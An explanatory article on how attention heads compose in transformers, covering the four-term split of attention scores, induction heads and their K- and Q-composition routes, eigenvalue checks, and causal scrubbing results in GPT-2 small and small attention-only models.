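# Composition between attention heads: queries, keys, values and virtual heads

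## What can a later attention head read from an earlier one?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates those lists layer by layer, then uses them to assign a probability to every candidate for the next token. Attention heads carry information from one token's list to another's. Heads in later layers can use what heads in earlier layers produced, and this composition, as researchers call it, lets two heads together do something that neither could do alone. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a sequence by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. It depends on a head in an earlier layer to find the place to copy from.

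Most of the vocabulary comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), an Anthropic paper on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a trained network computes. The paper covers models with at most two layers and only attention heads, so the concrete numbers here are for a slightly larger model, GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which interpretability researchers have studied more than almost any other. It has 12 layers of 12 heads. Researchers number both from zero and write 3.0, or L3H0, for head 0 of layer 3.

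### The residual stream

At every token position i the model keeps one vector x_i, a column of d numbers. In GPT-2 small d is 768. The vector starts out as the sum of two entries from learned tables, one for the token's identity (its embedding) and one for its position. Each component of the network then computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back in. The components are the attention heads and the MLP layers, small feed-forward networks that work on one position at a time. The running total is the residual stream. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the vector that arrives at a given layer as

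x_i = emb(t_i) + pos(i) + Σ_c Δ_c(i)

where t_i is the token at position i, c runs over all components before that layer, and Δ_c(i) is what component c added at position i.

This equation is exact, and composition depends on it. Components read the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and adding the products. Head 3.0's contribution to head 7.9's input is therefore one term in a sum, and we can isolate it without changing the other terms.

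Components can only add to the residual stream, so what a head adds in layer 0 is still there in layer 11 unless something in between adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this, clearing space by reading a signal and writing it back with the opposite sign.

Heads communicate through directions in the residual stream, and through sets of directions called subspaces. The 768 individual coordinates have no meaning of their own, because rotating the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, would give the same model. If two heads write to the same vector along perpendicular directions, a third head can read one signal without the other.

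### One attention head, step by step

An attention head moves information from source positions j to a destination position i. Its four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, do not change after training. In GPT-2 small, each head's internal vectors have width 64, much narrower than the residual stream.

1. It multiplies the stream vector at the destination by W_Q to get a query, q_i = W_Q x_i, and the stream vector at each source by W_K to get a key, k_j = W_K x_j.
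2. It takes the dot product of query and key. The result, s_ij = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j, is the attention score of source j for destination i.
3. It divides the scores by the square root of the head width (8 in GPT-2 small) and puts them through a softmax, which exponentiates each one and divides by the total. The weights A_ij that come out are positive and sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only positions up to and including i take part, since the model may not use tokens that come later.
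4. It multiplies each source vector by W_V to get a value, v_j = W_V x_j, and averages the values with the weights: r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
5. It multiplies the average by W_O, which brings it back to width 768, and adds the result to the stream at position i.

The weights A_ij for all pairs of positions form a table, the attention pattern, with one row per destination.

Queries, keys and values are convenient for running the model, but they are only stopovers. Elhage and colleagues showed that one can multiply them out, which leaves two matrices per head:

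W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, so that s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j

W_OV = W_O W_V, so that the head adds Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j at position i

| Matrix | Shape in GPT-2 small | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q, W_K, W_V | 64 × 768 each | turn a stream vector into a query, a key or a value |
| W_O | 768 × 64 | turns the averaged value into an addition to the stream |
| W_QK | 768 × 768, rank at most 64 | takes two stream vectors, returns one attention score |
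| W_OV | 768 × 768, rank at most 64 | takes the stream vector at a source, returns what the head writes |

(Some papers, Wang's among them, store W_Q, W_K and W_V the other way round and so write W_QK as W_Q W_Kᵀ. The product is the same matrix.)

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026), following earlier work, describes the QK matrix as capturing where information moves from and the OV matrix as capturing what moves. Once the attention pattern is given, the QK matrix has no further influence, and the head's output is a linear function of the residual stream.

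This account leaves out layer normalization. Before a head reads the stream, GPT-2 subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned rescaling and shift. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that interpretability work often omits this step. The omission is mostly harmless, because everything except the division is the same for every input and can be folded into the head's matrices and biases beforehand. The division multiplies whatever the head reads at a position by a single number, so the contributions of different components to that read keep their proportions. However, Elhage and colleagues point out that routes through different layers are scaled by different factors, which makes their strengths harder to compare.

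### Low rank, singular values and the Frobenius norm

W_QK and W_OV each have 589,824 entries, but each is built from two 768-by-64 factors that together hold only 98,304 numbers. Both matrices therefore have rank at most 64. Everything W_OV carries passes through a vector of width 64, so it can read from at most 64 independent directions in the 768-dimensional stream and write along at most 64.

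The singular value decomposition (SVD) makes those directions explicit. It splits any matrix M into a sum of simple pieces,

M = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

Each piece of M has an input direction v_k, an output direction u_k and a nonnegative strength σ_k, called the singular value. The input directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions. To apply M to a vector, we multiply the vector's component along each v_k by σ_k, place the result along u_k, and add up the results. The rank of M is the number of pieces with a strength above zero.

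For W_OV, the v_k are the directions a head reads from the source, and the u_k are the directions it writes along. Suppose a source vector consists of 2 units along v_1 and 5 units along a direction perpendicular to all the v_k. If the head attends only to that source, it writes 2σ_1 units along u_1, and the 5 units contribute nothing to the output.

Both sides of W_QK take inputs, the destination vector x_i and the source vector x_j. The attention score is a sum over k of the products σ_k (u_kᵀ x_i)(v_kᵀ x_j), where u_k is a direction on the query side and v_k is the matching direction on the key side. Each term raises the score when x_i's component along u_k and x_j's component along v_k have the same sign, and contributes nothing when either component is zero.

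The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of a matrix. Like the length of a vector, it is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A matrix with 3 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has a Frobenius norm of 5. The norm is also the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so rotating the stream leaves it unchanged. If the matrix is applied to vectors of length one pointing in random directions, the average squared length of the outputs is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the input dimension d.

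The norm is useful here when applied to the product of two heads' matrices. If the earlier head writes only along directions that the later head's matrix maps to zero, the product and its norm are zero. The norm grows as the directions the earlier head writes along overlap more with those the later head's matrix responds to, and as the singular values on the overlapping directions increase.

### Which heads can read which

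In any pair of heads, the earlier one is the writer head and the later one is the reader head. Two heads in the same layer can't read from each other, because all 12 heads of a layer start from the same stream vectors and run in parallel, and the model adds their outputs only after they have finished. This is a little harder to see in the usual description of a transformer, which stacks the results of all heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one big output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and showed that the operation is identical to running each head alone and adding the outputs.

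A head in any later layer receives a residual stream that contains the earlier head's output, because the stream is a sum that keeps every earlier term.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 11 + 10 + … + 1 = 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer. Each pair of layers has 12 × 12 = 144 combinations of a writing head and a reading head, so the model has 66 × 144 = 9,504 ordered pairs of heads. The same calculation gives 507,904 for Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 32 layers of 32 heads.

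Each head reads from and writes to the 768-dimensional stream through subspaces of at most 64 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues stress that heads can easily avoid significant interaction for this reason, so most of these pairs could in principle be independent. But the heads can't all write to separate subspaces, because 144 heads at 64 dimensions each would need 9,216 dimensions, twelve times what the stream has, and the MLP layers write to the same stream. Some overlap between heads is therefore unavoidable, and overlap alone is weak evidence that one head depends on another.

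An earlier head can also affect a later one indirectly, when an MLP layer or a third head reads the earlier head's output and adds something new that the later head then reads. One can multiply out the direct route into a single matrix, but not a route through an MLP layer, because the layer is nonlinear. Here, composition between two heads means the direct route.

### Three ways in

A reader head touches the stream through three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, and the writer's output can enter through any of them. Elhage and colleagues accordingly distinguish three kinds of composition:

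- In Q-composition, the reader's queries depend on what the writer added at the destination position.
- In K-composition, the reader's keys depend on what the writer added at the source positions.
- In V-composition, the reader's values depend on what the writer added at the source positions.

A previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one, shows how key, value and query composition differ. Suppose that in the phrase "the old grey cat" this head has added information about "grey" to the residual stream at "cat". A later head that uses this information in its keys can attend to "cat" because the previous word was "grey". If the later head uses the information in its values instead, this doesn't affect whether it attends to "cat", but when it does, it moves information about "grey" to the destination. When "cat" is the destination, a later head that uses the information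 in its queries can attend to earlier positions related to "grey".

Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, and V-composition changes what it moves. A change in queries or keys goes through the softmax, where a higher score for one position takes weight away from all the others, and the result is an attention pattern that the later head could not have produced from the tokens alone. A change in values leaves the pattern unchanged. The earlier head moves information from one position to a second, the later head moves it on to a third, and Elhage and colleagues call the combined move a virtual attention head.

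*Talking Heads* (2024) gives examples of both V-composition and Q-composition in GPT-2 small. In the V-composition example, head 3.0 attends from a repeated token back to its first occurrence, and head 7.9 takes what head 3.0 writes into its values. In the Q-composition example, the outputs of a group of inhibition heads enter the queries of later heads that copy a name to the output, and steer their attention away from a name that has already appeared twice.

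Some of the evidence for links between attention heads comes from the weights alone. A researcher multiplies the later head's matrix by the earlier head's and computes a composition score from the size of the product. The score covers every possible input at once but, as Wang points out, it shows which connections the weights permit rather than how much the model uses them. The rest of the evidence comes from interventions, in which the researcher runs the model on actual text, changes the earlier head's output, and records whether the later head's attention or the model's prediction changes.

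## How does an earlier head change where a later head attends?

The attention score s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j depends on two residual stream vectors, x_i at the destination and x_j at the source. An earlier head runs at every position, so it has usually added something to both. We can separate what it added from the rest of the stream and work out how much of the score depends on it.

### Splitting the score into four terms

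Take one writer head and one reader head. Write Δ_i for what the writer added at position i, and x̄_i for the rest of the stream there, so that x_i = x̄_i + Δ_i and x_j = x̄_j + Δ_j. Substituting both sums into the score and multiplying out gives

s_ij = x̄_iᵀ W_QK x̄_j + x̄_iᵀ W_QK Δ_j + Δ_iᵀ W_QK x̄_j + Δ_iᵀ W_QK Δ_j

The expansion is exact and follows the same algebra as (a + b)(c + d) = ac + ad + bc + bd. To find the weights behind each term, we write the writer's addition Δ_i as W_OV u_i, where W_OV is its OV matrix and u_i is the average of the stream vectors it attended to from position i. This substitution leaves one fixed matrix in the middle of each term, as Wang derives. In the table below, W_QK belongs to the reader and W_OV to the writer.

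| Where the writer enters | Term | Matrix | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither side | x̄_iᵀ W_QK x̄_j | W_QK | 0.5 |
| key side (K-composition) | x̄_iᵀ W_QK Δ_j | W_QK W_OV | 2 |
| query side (Q-composition) | Δ_iᵀ W_QK x̄_j | W_QKᵀ W_OV | 1.5 |
| both sides | Δ_iᵀ W_QK Δ_j | W_OVᵀ W_QK W_OV | 6 |

The Q-composition row transposes W_QK so that the earlier head's output feeds into the query side. Without the transpose, the product W_QK W_OV feeds that output into the key side.

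The last column comes from a reader whose score is (x_i·e1)(x_j·e2), where e1 and e2 are perpendicular unit vectors. The score is high when the destination has a large component along e1 and the source has a large component along e2. Without the writer, the stream holds 1·e1 at the destination and 0.5·e2 at the source, so the score is 0.5. The writer adds 3·e1 at the destination and 2·e2 at the source, which raises the score to 4 × 2.5 = 10, the sum of the four terms.

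The both-sides term contributes 6 of that 10, so it is hard to say how much of the writer's effect is K-composition and how much is Q-composition. Removing the writer's addition from the keys alone lowers the score by 8, and removing it from the queries alone lowers it by 7.5. Removing it from both lowers the score by 9.5, not by the sum of 15.5, because each one-sided removal also removes the both-sides term.

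Researchers have handled this in different ways. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, measure contributions on one side at a time and leave the other side's vector whole. In the example, their method would credit the writer with 7.5 on the destination side and 8 on the source side, and both figures would include the 6.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, count the interaction as part of the key change instead. They added a vector associated with some concept to the stream at one of ten token positions, and asked three open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters to name the position. The experimenters made this change, not an attention head, but the algebra is the same. They split the resulting change in attention scores into the change in the keys times the new query,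 and the old keys times the change in the query. In our example that gives 8 and 1.5. In every model, removing the key part lowered accuracy more than removing the query part, although some of that difference may be due to the interaction.

Zou and colleagues also found that the size of a key change matters less than how large the query's component is along the direction of that change. They compared concepts that the models located reliably with concepts that they often missed. For the reliable concepts, the keys changed 1.08 to 1.22 times as much along the main direction of change, depending on the model, while the query's component along that direction was 1.20 to 1.80 times as large. The score at the position the heads should attend to rose 1.76 to 5.31 times as much.

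In real models, layer normalization scales all four terms for a given i and j by the same factor, and the split stays exact as long as we keep the factor from the actual run. If we delete the writer's output and rerun the model, the factor changes too, so the score won't drop by exactly the sum of the writer's three terms. Many models also add constant biases to queries and keys, and models with rotary position embeddings, such as Pythia, rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position. Franco and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, one can move both the biases and the rotations into the stream vectors and keep a single QK matrix per head.

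### Every path in a two-layer model

The four-term split singles out one writer and leaves every other head in the rest of the stream. Elhage and colleagues expanded the score over all the earlier heads at once, for a second-layer head in an attention-only model with two layers. The stream that such a head reads contains only the token embeddings and the outputs of the first-layer heads. (Their models add position information to queries and keys directly, so it never enters the stream.) Each first-layer output is in turn a weighted average of token embeddings, multiplied by that head's OV matrix. Everything therefore goes back to tokens, and the score becomes a sum of terms of the form

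A_q ⊗ A_k ⊗ W

A_q is a query-side attention pattern, A_k is a key-side attention pattern, and W is a matrix with one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. The symbol ⊗ keeps apart operations on different things: the two patterns move information between positions, and W compares token contents. For destination i and source j, the term adds this amount to the score:

Σ_m Σ_n (A_q)_im (A_k)_jn W[t_m, t_n]

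The query-side head attends from the destination to positions m, and the key-side head attends from the source to positions n. The entries of W give a score for how well each token at a position m matches each token at a position n, and we average these scores using both heads' attention weights. If one side has no head, its attention pattern is the identity, Id, so we use the token at the destination or source itself.

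The terms fall into four families, where W_E is the embedding matrix, which turns a token into its stream vector. The counts are for a model with 12 heads in its first layer.

| A_q | A_k | W | Number of terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Id | Id | W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E | 1 |
| Id | pattern of head h | W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV^h W_E | 12 |
| pattern of head h | Id | W_Eᵀ (W_OV^h)ᵀ W_QK W_E | 12 |
| pattern of head h | pattern of head g | W_Eᵀ (W_OV^h)ᵀ W_QK W_OV^g W_E | 144 |

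Suppose a text contains "the old grey cat" and later "grey" again, and a previous-token head at "cat" puts weight 0.9 on "grey" and 0.1 on "old". In the term with Id on the query side and this head's pattern on the key side, suppose W has the entry 5 for "grey" with "grey" and 1 for "grey" with "old". When the second "grey" is the destination, this term adds 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 to the attention score for the source "cat". The term compares the second "grey" with the word before "cat" rather than with "cat" itself, which is also how an induction head finds the token to copy.

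Elhage and colleagues use a six-dimensional tensor to describe how earlier heads change a later head's attention scores. Its input is two tables, one for the query side and one for the key side, each with a row per position and a column per residual stream dimension. These tables account for four of the six indices, and the other two are the destination and source positions of the resulting scores. In a one-layer model, ordinary matrix multiplication is enough because each position's query and key depend only on that position's own vector.

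Of the 144 terms in the last row, 132 have different heads on the two sides. Suppose head h is on the query side and head g is on the key side. When we study one writer at a time, the other head belongs to the rest of the stream, so the term counts as part of h's Q-composition and of g's K-composition, not as a both-sides term. A reader can therefore depend on two earlier heads jointly, and adding h's and g's separate effects on it will count the joint part twice.

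The expansion is a fixed function of the tokens only if we hold the first-layer attention patterns constant, because the model computes those patterns afresh for each text. In models with MLP layers, we also can't trace everything back to tokens, but the four-term split still holds because it only requires the stream to be a sum.

### What the softmax does to the four terms

A source's attention weight after the softmax depends only on its score relative to those of the other sources. Zou and colleagues express the new weight on a source as proportional to the old weight times e^(change in score).

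To see the consequence, we add a second source to the example. It also holds 0.5·e2, but the writer adds nothing to it. For simplicity, the scores are already divided by the square root of the head width.

| What the writer adds | Score of source j | Score of the other source | Weight on j |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 3·e1 at the destination | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 2·e2 at source j | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
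| both | 10 | 2 | 0.9997 |

The earlier head's output at the destination quadruples both attention scores. While the two sources have the same key, their scores stay equal and the attention pattern doesn't change. Once the keys differ, the same output widens the gap between the scores from 2 to 8. Q-composition can therefore redirect attention only among sources whose keys already differ along the directions that the query uses.

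A head with a fixed pattern is linear, so halving its input halves its output. V-composition is also linear once we know both attention patterns, so two V-composed heads behave like one. We can't rewrite Q- or K-composition as a single head with a fixed pattern, because the writer's output passes through the softmax, which isn't linear. In the example, halving everything the writer adds reduces the gap between the scores from 8 to 2.5, but the weight on source j only falls from 0.9997 to 0.92. Removing the writer reduces the weight to 0.5. The four terms add up in the score, but in the weight they become factors, e^0.5 × e^2 × e^1.5 × e^6, and the softmax divides their product by a total that depends on every other source. We therefore can't assign a share of the final weight to any one term.

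Interpretability researchers often record a later head's attention pattern on a given text and treat it as fixed, but this hides Q- and K-composition. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe the problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. After a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally, the model completes a later "Aunt" with "Sally". Their earlier method, which held attention patterns fixed, correctly traced the prediction to the first "Sally" but didn't explain why the heads attended there.

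Their newer method expands each score as above, with features in place of writer heads. (A feature is a direction in the stream with a recognisable meaning, which a separately trained network extracts.) On this prompt, part of the score came from a feature for names of aunts and uncles at the first "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues scaled this feature down only where it entered the attention scores of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They say that their expansion explains the scores but not the competition between positions, and that they still have to look for important inhibitory effects by hand.

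ACC++, the tracing method of Franco and colleagues, accounts for the competition between source tokens for attention. It recomputes the whole row of attention weights as it removes contributions, and stops when the weight on the chosen source falls below a threshold. An earlier version used a linear function in place of the softmax and produced much larger circuits. For GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence like "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the average number of links fell from 639 to 154 in the new version. Some of this reduction comes from matching each component to individual directions more precisely, which the new version also does.

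When one source has nearly all the attention weight, small changes in the writer's output barely change the weights. In the last row of the table above, the weight on j would still exceed 0.998 if the writer's additions shrank by a tenth. Elhage and colleagues warn that gradient-based methods, which measure the effect of very small changes, can miss a writer that the attention pattern depends on completely.

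### How large can the both-sides term be?

Wang's map of GPT-2 small gives each pair of heads a K-composition score and a Q-composition score but no score for the both-sides matrix. The reason is a bound. To get the K-composition score, one divides the Frobenius norm of W_QK W_OV by the norms of the two factors. The both-sides matrix contains the writer twice, so its score is

‖W_OVᵀ W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖²)

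The norm of a product is never larger than the product of the norms. The numerator is W_OVᵀ times (W_QK W_OV), so it is at most ‖W_OV‖ ‖W_QK W_OV‖. One factor of ‖W_OV‖ cancels, leaving the K-composition score. Grouping the matrices the other way gives the Q-composition score. The both-sides score therefore cannot exceed either of them, and if either is zero, the both-sides term is zero on every input. Across all 9,504 pairs in GPT-2 small, Wang found that the both-sides score was at most 0.35 times the smaller of the other two.

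This is a good reason to leave the both-sides matrix out of a list of possible connections. It doesn't follow that the term is small on a given input. Suppose that the writer in the example writes 3·e1 when it reads one direction and 2·e2 when it reads another, perpendicular one. Its Frobenius norm is √13, and the scores are 2/√13 ≈ 0.55 for K-composition, 3/√13 ≈ 0.83 for Q-composition and 6/13 ≈ 0.46 for both sides. The bound holds, and yet the both-sides term contributes 6 of the 10 points. (At 0.83 times the smaller score, this writer is more extreme than any pair in GPT-2 small.)

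The composition scores divide out the size of the writer's matrix, but that size strongly affects the attention score. If the writer's output doubles, the key-side and query-side terms double to 4 and 3 and the both-sides term quadruples to 24, while all three composition scores stay the same. Unlike the both-sides term, the one-sided terms also depend on what the rest of the stream contains. If nothing else had written along e1 at the destination or along e2 at the source, only the both-sides term would be nonzero, and the attention score would be 6.

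## How do two heads combine into an induction head?

A common example of an induction head uses the name "Dursley" from *Harry Potter*, which the model splits into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When the name appears a second time and the model has read as far as "urs", the induction head attends to the earlier "ley" and raises the probability of "ley" as the next token. The head can't find that position from the token embeddings alone, because the destination holds "urs", the source holds "ley", and nothing in the two embeddings connects them. A head in an earlier layer has to supply the connection, either at the source, where the induction head's keys can read it, or at the destination, where its queries can read it.

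### The route through the keys

Here the earlier head is a previous-token head. We can write the text as A B … A, where A is "urs" and B is "ley".

1. At B, the previous-token head attends to A and adds a transformed copy of A's embedding. The stream at B now holds B's own embedding and a record that A came just before.
2. The induction head computes a key at B, and its W_K picks up the record of A.
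3. At the second A, the induction head computes a query from A's own embedding.
4. The query and the key match, so B gets a high attention score and, after the softmax, most of the weight.
5. The induction head's OV matrix reads B's embedding and writes to the stream at the second A. At the end of the model the unembedding matrix, W_U, turns that stream vector into one score per vocabulary token (a logit), and B's logit goes up.

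The keys and the values have to read different parts of the stream at B. If W_V also picked up the record of A, the head would raise the probability of A as well as B.

In the expansion of the attention score, step 4 is the term with no head on the query side and the previous-token head on the key side. For destination i and source j it adds

Σ_n (A_prev)_jn W[t_i, t_n], with W = W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV W_E

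where W_QK belongs to the induction head, and A_prev and W_OV belong to the previous-token head. If the previous-token head puts all its weight on position j − 1, the sum reduces to W[t_i, t_{j−1}], the entry of W for the current token and the token before the source. We want this to be large when the two tokens are the same and small otherwise, so W needs large entries on its diagonal. Such a W is a token-matching matrix.

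In this example, the sequence is START A B C D A, the second A is the destination, and W has 6 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The scores are already divided by the square root of the head width. The table compares a perfect previous-token head with one that puts 0.7 of its weight on the previous token and 0.3 on the current one.

| Source | Token before it | Score, perfect head | Score, 0.7/0.3 head |
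|---|---|---|---|
| START | none | 0 | 0 |
| first A | START | 0 | 1.8 |
| B | A | 6 | 4.2 |
| C | B | 0 | 0 |
| D | C | 0 | 0 |
| second A | D | 0 | 1.8 |
| **Weight on B after the softmax** | | 0.99 | 0.82 |

If W also had a 6 in the entry for A with C, then D would score as high as B, and the head would split its attention between them. Moderate entries for related tokens do less harm, and they let the head continue sequences that repeat only approximately, which Elhage and colleagues also observed. On the output side, step 5 likewise requires W_U W_OV W_E, now with the induction head's own W_OV, to have a large diagonal so that attending to a token raises that token's logit.

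This route takes two layers because B and the second A share no information at the start, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), small two-layer transformers trained on a stripped-down version of the task learned previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, while single-layer models failed. One-layer models can imitate induction in special cases, though. Elhage and colleagues describe a tokenizer that keeps " Ralph" whole after a space but splits "Ralph" into "R" and "alph" elsewhere. A single head can learn to attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and predict "alph", but it has to learn this separately for each name.

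### The route through the queries

The other route starts at the second A. Its earlier head is a duplicate-token head, which attends to earlier copies of the current token. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes this route alongside the K-composition route.

1. At the second A, the duplicate-token head matches A with A and attends to the first one, at position p.
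2. It copies the position embedding found there, pos(p), into the stream at the second A.
3. The induction head reads pos(p) into its query. Its keys carry each source's own position embedding.
4. Its QK matrix gives the highest score to the source at position p + 1, which is B.
5. Its OV matrix copies B, as before.

People also call this pointer arithmetic, since the heads pass on an address and add one to it. Li and colleagues note that the addition takes place inside the later head's QK matrix. With sinusoidal position embeddings, a fixed matrix can do this by rotation. Suppose two coordinates of pos(p) are cos(ωp) and sin(ωp). Rotating them by the angle ω gives the coordinates of pos(p + 1) for every p, and the dot product of the result with the same coordinates of pos(j) is cos(ω(j − p − 1)), which has a maximum at j = p + 1. One slow frequency gives a nearly flat peak, so the matrix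 has to add up several frequencies to single out one position. GPT-2's position embeddings are learned, but according to *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* they lie along a helix, on which moving one position forward is also a rotation plus a small constant shift.

The two routes need different positional information. In K-composition, the previous-token head only has to locate the token just before the current one and pass on its identity. In Q-composition, a head has to read an absolute position as a value and write it elsewhere, which works only if position is in the residual stream, as it is in GPT-2. Elhage and colleagues' models add position only to queries and keys, which rules out this kind of pointer arithmetic. Rotary encoding, which Jonasson (2025) describes as widely used in modern models in *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, also rules it out. *Induction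 heads—illustrated*, a set of annotated diagrams, notes that Q-composition induction heads seem to form less easily than K-composition ones and attributes much of this to architecture.

Li and colleagues were interested in the Q-composition version because it resembles a theory of human memory. When people recall a list of words in any order, they tend to follow each word with one they studied near it, more often a later word than an earlier one. The contextual maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model explains this with a context vector that drifts slowly from word to word. During study, the model links each word to the context just before it. Recalling a word brings back that word's context, which cues the next word. Li and colleagues showed that one can rewrite CMR as a two-layer transformer with a Q-composition induction head, in which the context vector takes the place of the position embedding.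 The drift of the context then provides the step from one position to the next, so no matrix has to shift the position by one.

Li and colleagues also measured how strongly heads in twelve language models attend to tokens at different distances from the match, and fitted CMR to the results. For the 20 best induction heads the average error was 0.11, against 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of parameters. This is good evidence that induction heads have a human-like bias towards nearby and later tokens. The evidence that they use Q-composition is weak, because eleven of the twelve models use rotary encoding and CMR also fitted a duplicate-token head in GPT-2 small that isn't an induction head. Li and colleagues leave open whether CMR describes the mechanism in larger models.

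### Repeated random tokens

The standard test for induction heads uses repeated random tokens. In the version given in *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), the text is a start marker, then n random tokens, then a second copy of those tokens. At position t in the second copy, an induction head should attend to position t − n + 1, the token right after the current token's earlier occurrence. In the first copy there is nothing to match, and induction heads typically attend to the start marker, where their value vectors are small, so they write little.

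Elhage and colleagues tested their two-layer model on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, and its induction heads attended to the right tokens. They call this probably the hardest test for such heads, because statistics about which token usually follows which don't help. The test also shows that the heads respond to the repetition itself, since the model can't have seen the sequence in training. But it can't distinguish the two routes, because both lead to the same attention pattern.

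Li and colleagues score each head by the share of its attention that goes to source tokens whose preceding token matches the current one. In GPT-2 small, head 5.1 scored highest on a prompt with two copies of 100 common English words.

### Eigenvalues, and a charge of circularity

The random-token test measures behaviour, but Elhage and colleagues also checked the weights for the two matrices that the K-composition account requires, a matching matrix W and a copying matrix W_U W_OV W_E. Both have a row and a column for every token in a vocabulary of about 50,000, so they are too large to inspect entry by entry.

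Li and colleagues used eigenvalues as a summary. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M only rescales, so that Mv = λv, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. Here v is a weighted mix of tokens. If λ is positive, the mix raises its own score, which is roughly what matching and copying mean. They reduce the eigenvalues to a single figure by dividing their sum by the sum of their absolute values. This gives 1 if all are positive and about 0 for a random matrix, which has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones.

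A matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which swaps two tokens, has eigenvalues 1 and −1 and scores 0, while the identity matrix, which copies both, scores 1. Elhage and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't guarantee copying for every token. The matrix with rows (−1, 3) and (−2, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2 and scores 1, even though its first token lowers its own logit.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" plots every head in the model by how positive its QK and OV eigenvalues are, and all the induction heads fall in the extreme corner where both are positive. This could seem circular, because these heads were selected for having larger K-composition with a first-layer head than chance would produce, and the positive QK eigenvalues were then found in that same K-composition term. But according to the paper, a large term need not be positive, and selecting on K-composition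 gives no reason to expect positive OV eigenvalues either.

I think the answer holds, because reversing the sign of W leaves its norm the same and turns every positive eigenvalue negative.

The composition score they used to pick the heads later turned out to have a bug that made it especially sensitive to matching between query and key. The selection was therefore less independent of the check than they had thought, but the faulty score also ignored sign.

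### Matching more than one token

The corrected scores also showed that two of the induction heads read from a second first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens and not just the previous one.

A head that matches only a single token does poorly on common words. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) points to articles such as "the" and prefixes such as "New", which can have many successors within one text. Suppose a text contains "to New York" and "in New Jersey", and now reads "in New". Both "York" and "Jersey" follow an earlier "New", so the matching term gives them equal scores. Matching the word before "New" as well would favor "Jersey".

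Elhage and colleagues suggest that some heads do this with a term that has an earlier head on both the query and key sides. On the query side, a previous-token head brings "in" to the current "New". On the key side, a head that attends two tokens back brings "in" to "Jersey" and "to" to "York". If this second match adds 3 to the score of "Jersey", the induction head's attention shifts from an even split to about 0.95 on "Jersey" and 0.05 on "York". It now depends on three signals from earlier heads, one of them through its queries.

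### Scrubbing the simple account

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a method for testing how much of a model's behavior a proposed mechanism explains, such as how much of an induction head's work the simple K-composition account explains. A hypothesis about a mechanism implies that some activations don't matter. The researcher replaces those with activations from another, randomly chosen text and checks whether the model still predicts as well as before.

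In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, Chan and colleagues (2022) applied causal scrubbing to an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads. They identified two induction heads, 1.5 and 1.6, and a previous-token head, 0.0, and evaluated the model on web text after tokens for which induction tends to help. The model's loss, a penalty for giving the true next token a low probability, was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received a different text. Each figure in the table is the percentage of this 0.053 gap that the model recovers when the induction heads receive only the inputs that the hypothesis allows.

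| What the induction heads may use | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account: token embeddings for queries and values, the previous token via head 0.0 for keys | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| All first-layer heads, with attention patterns from another text | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| The same, with the last three positions for queries and keys | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| The same, but with head 0.0 and heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 running normally for queries and keys | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
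| As in the third row, but with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 treated as attending only to the current token for queries | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
| The same, plus a rule for when head 0.0 departs from the previous token | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

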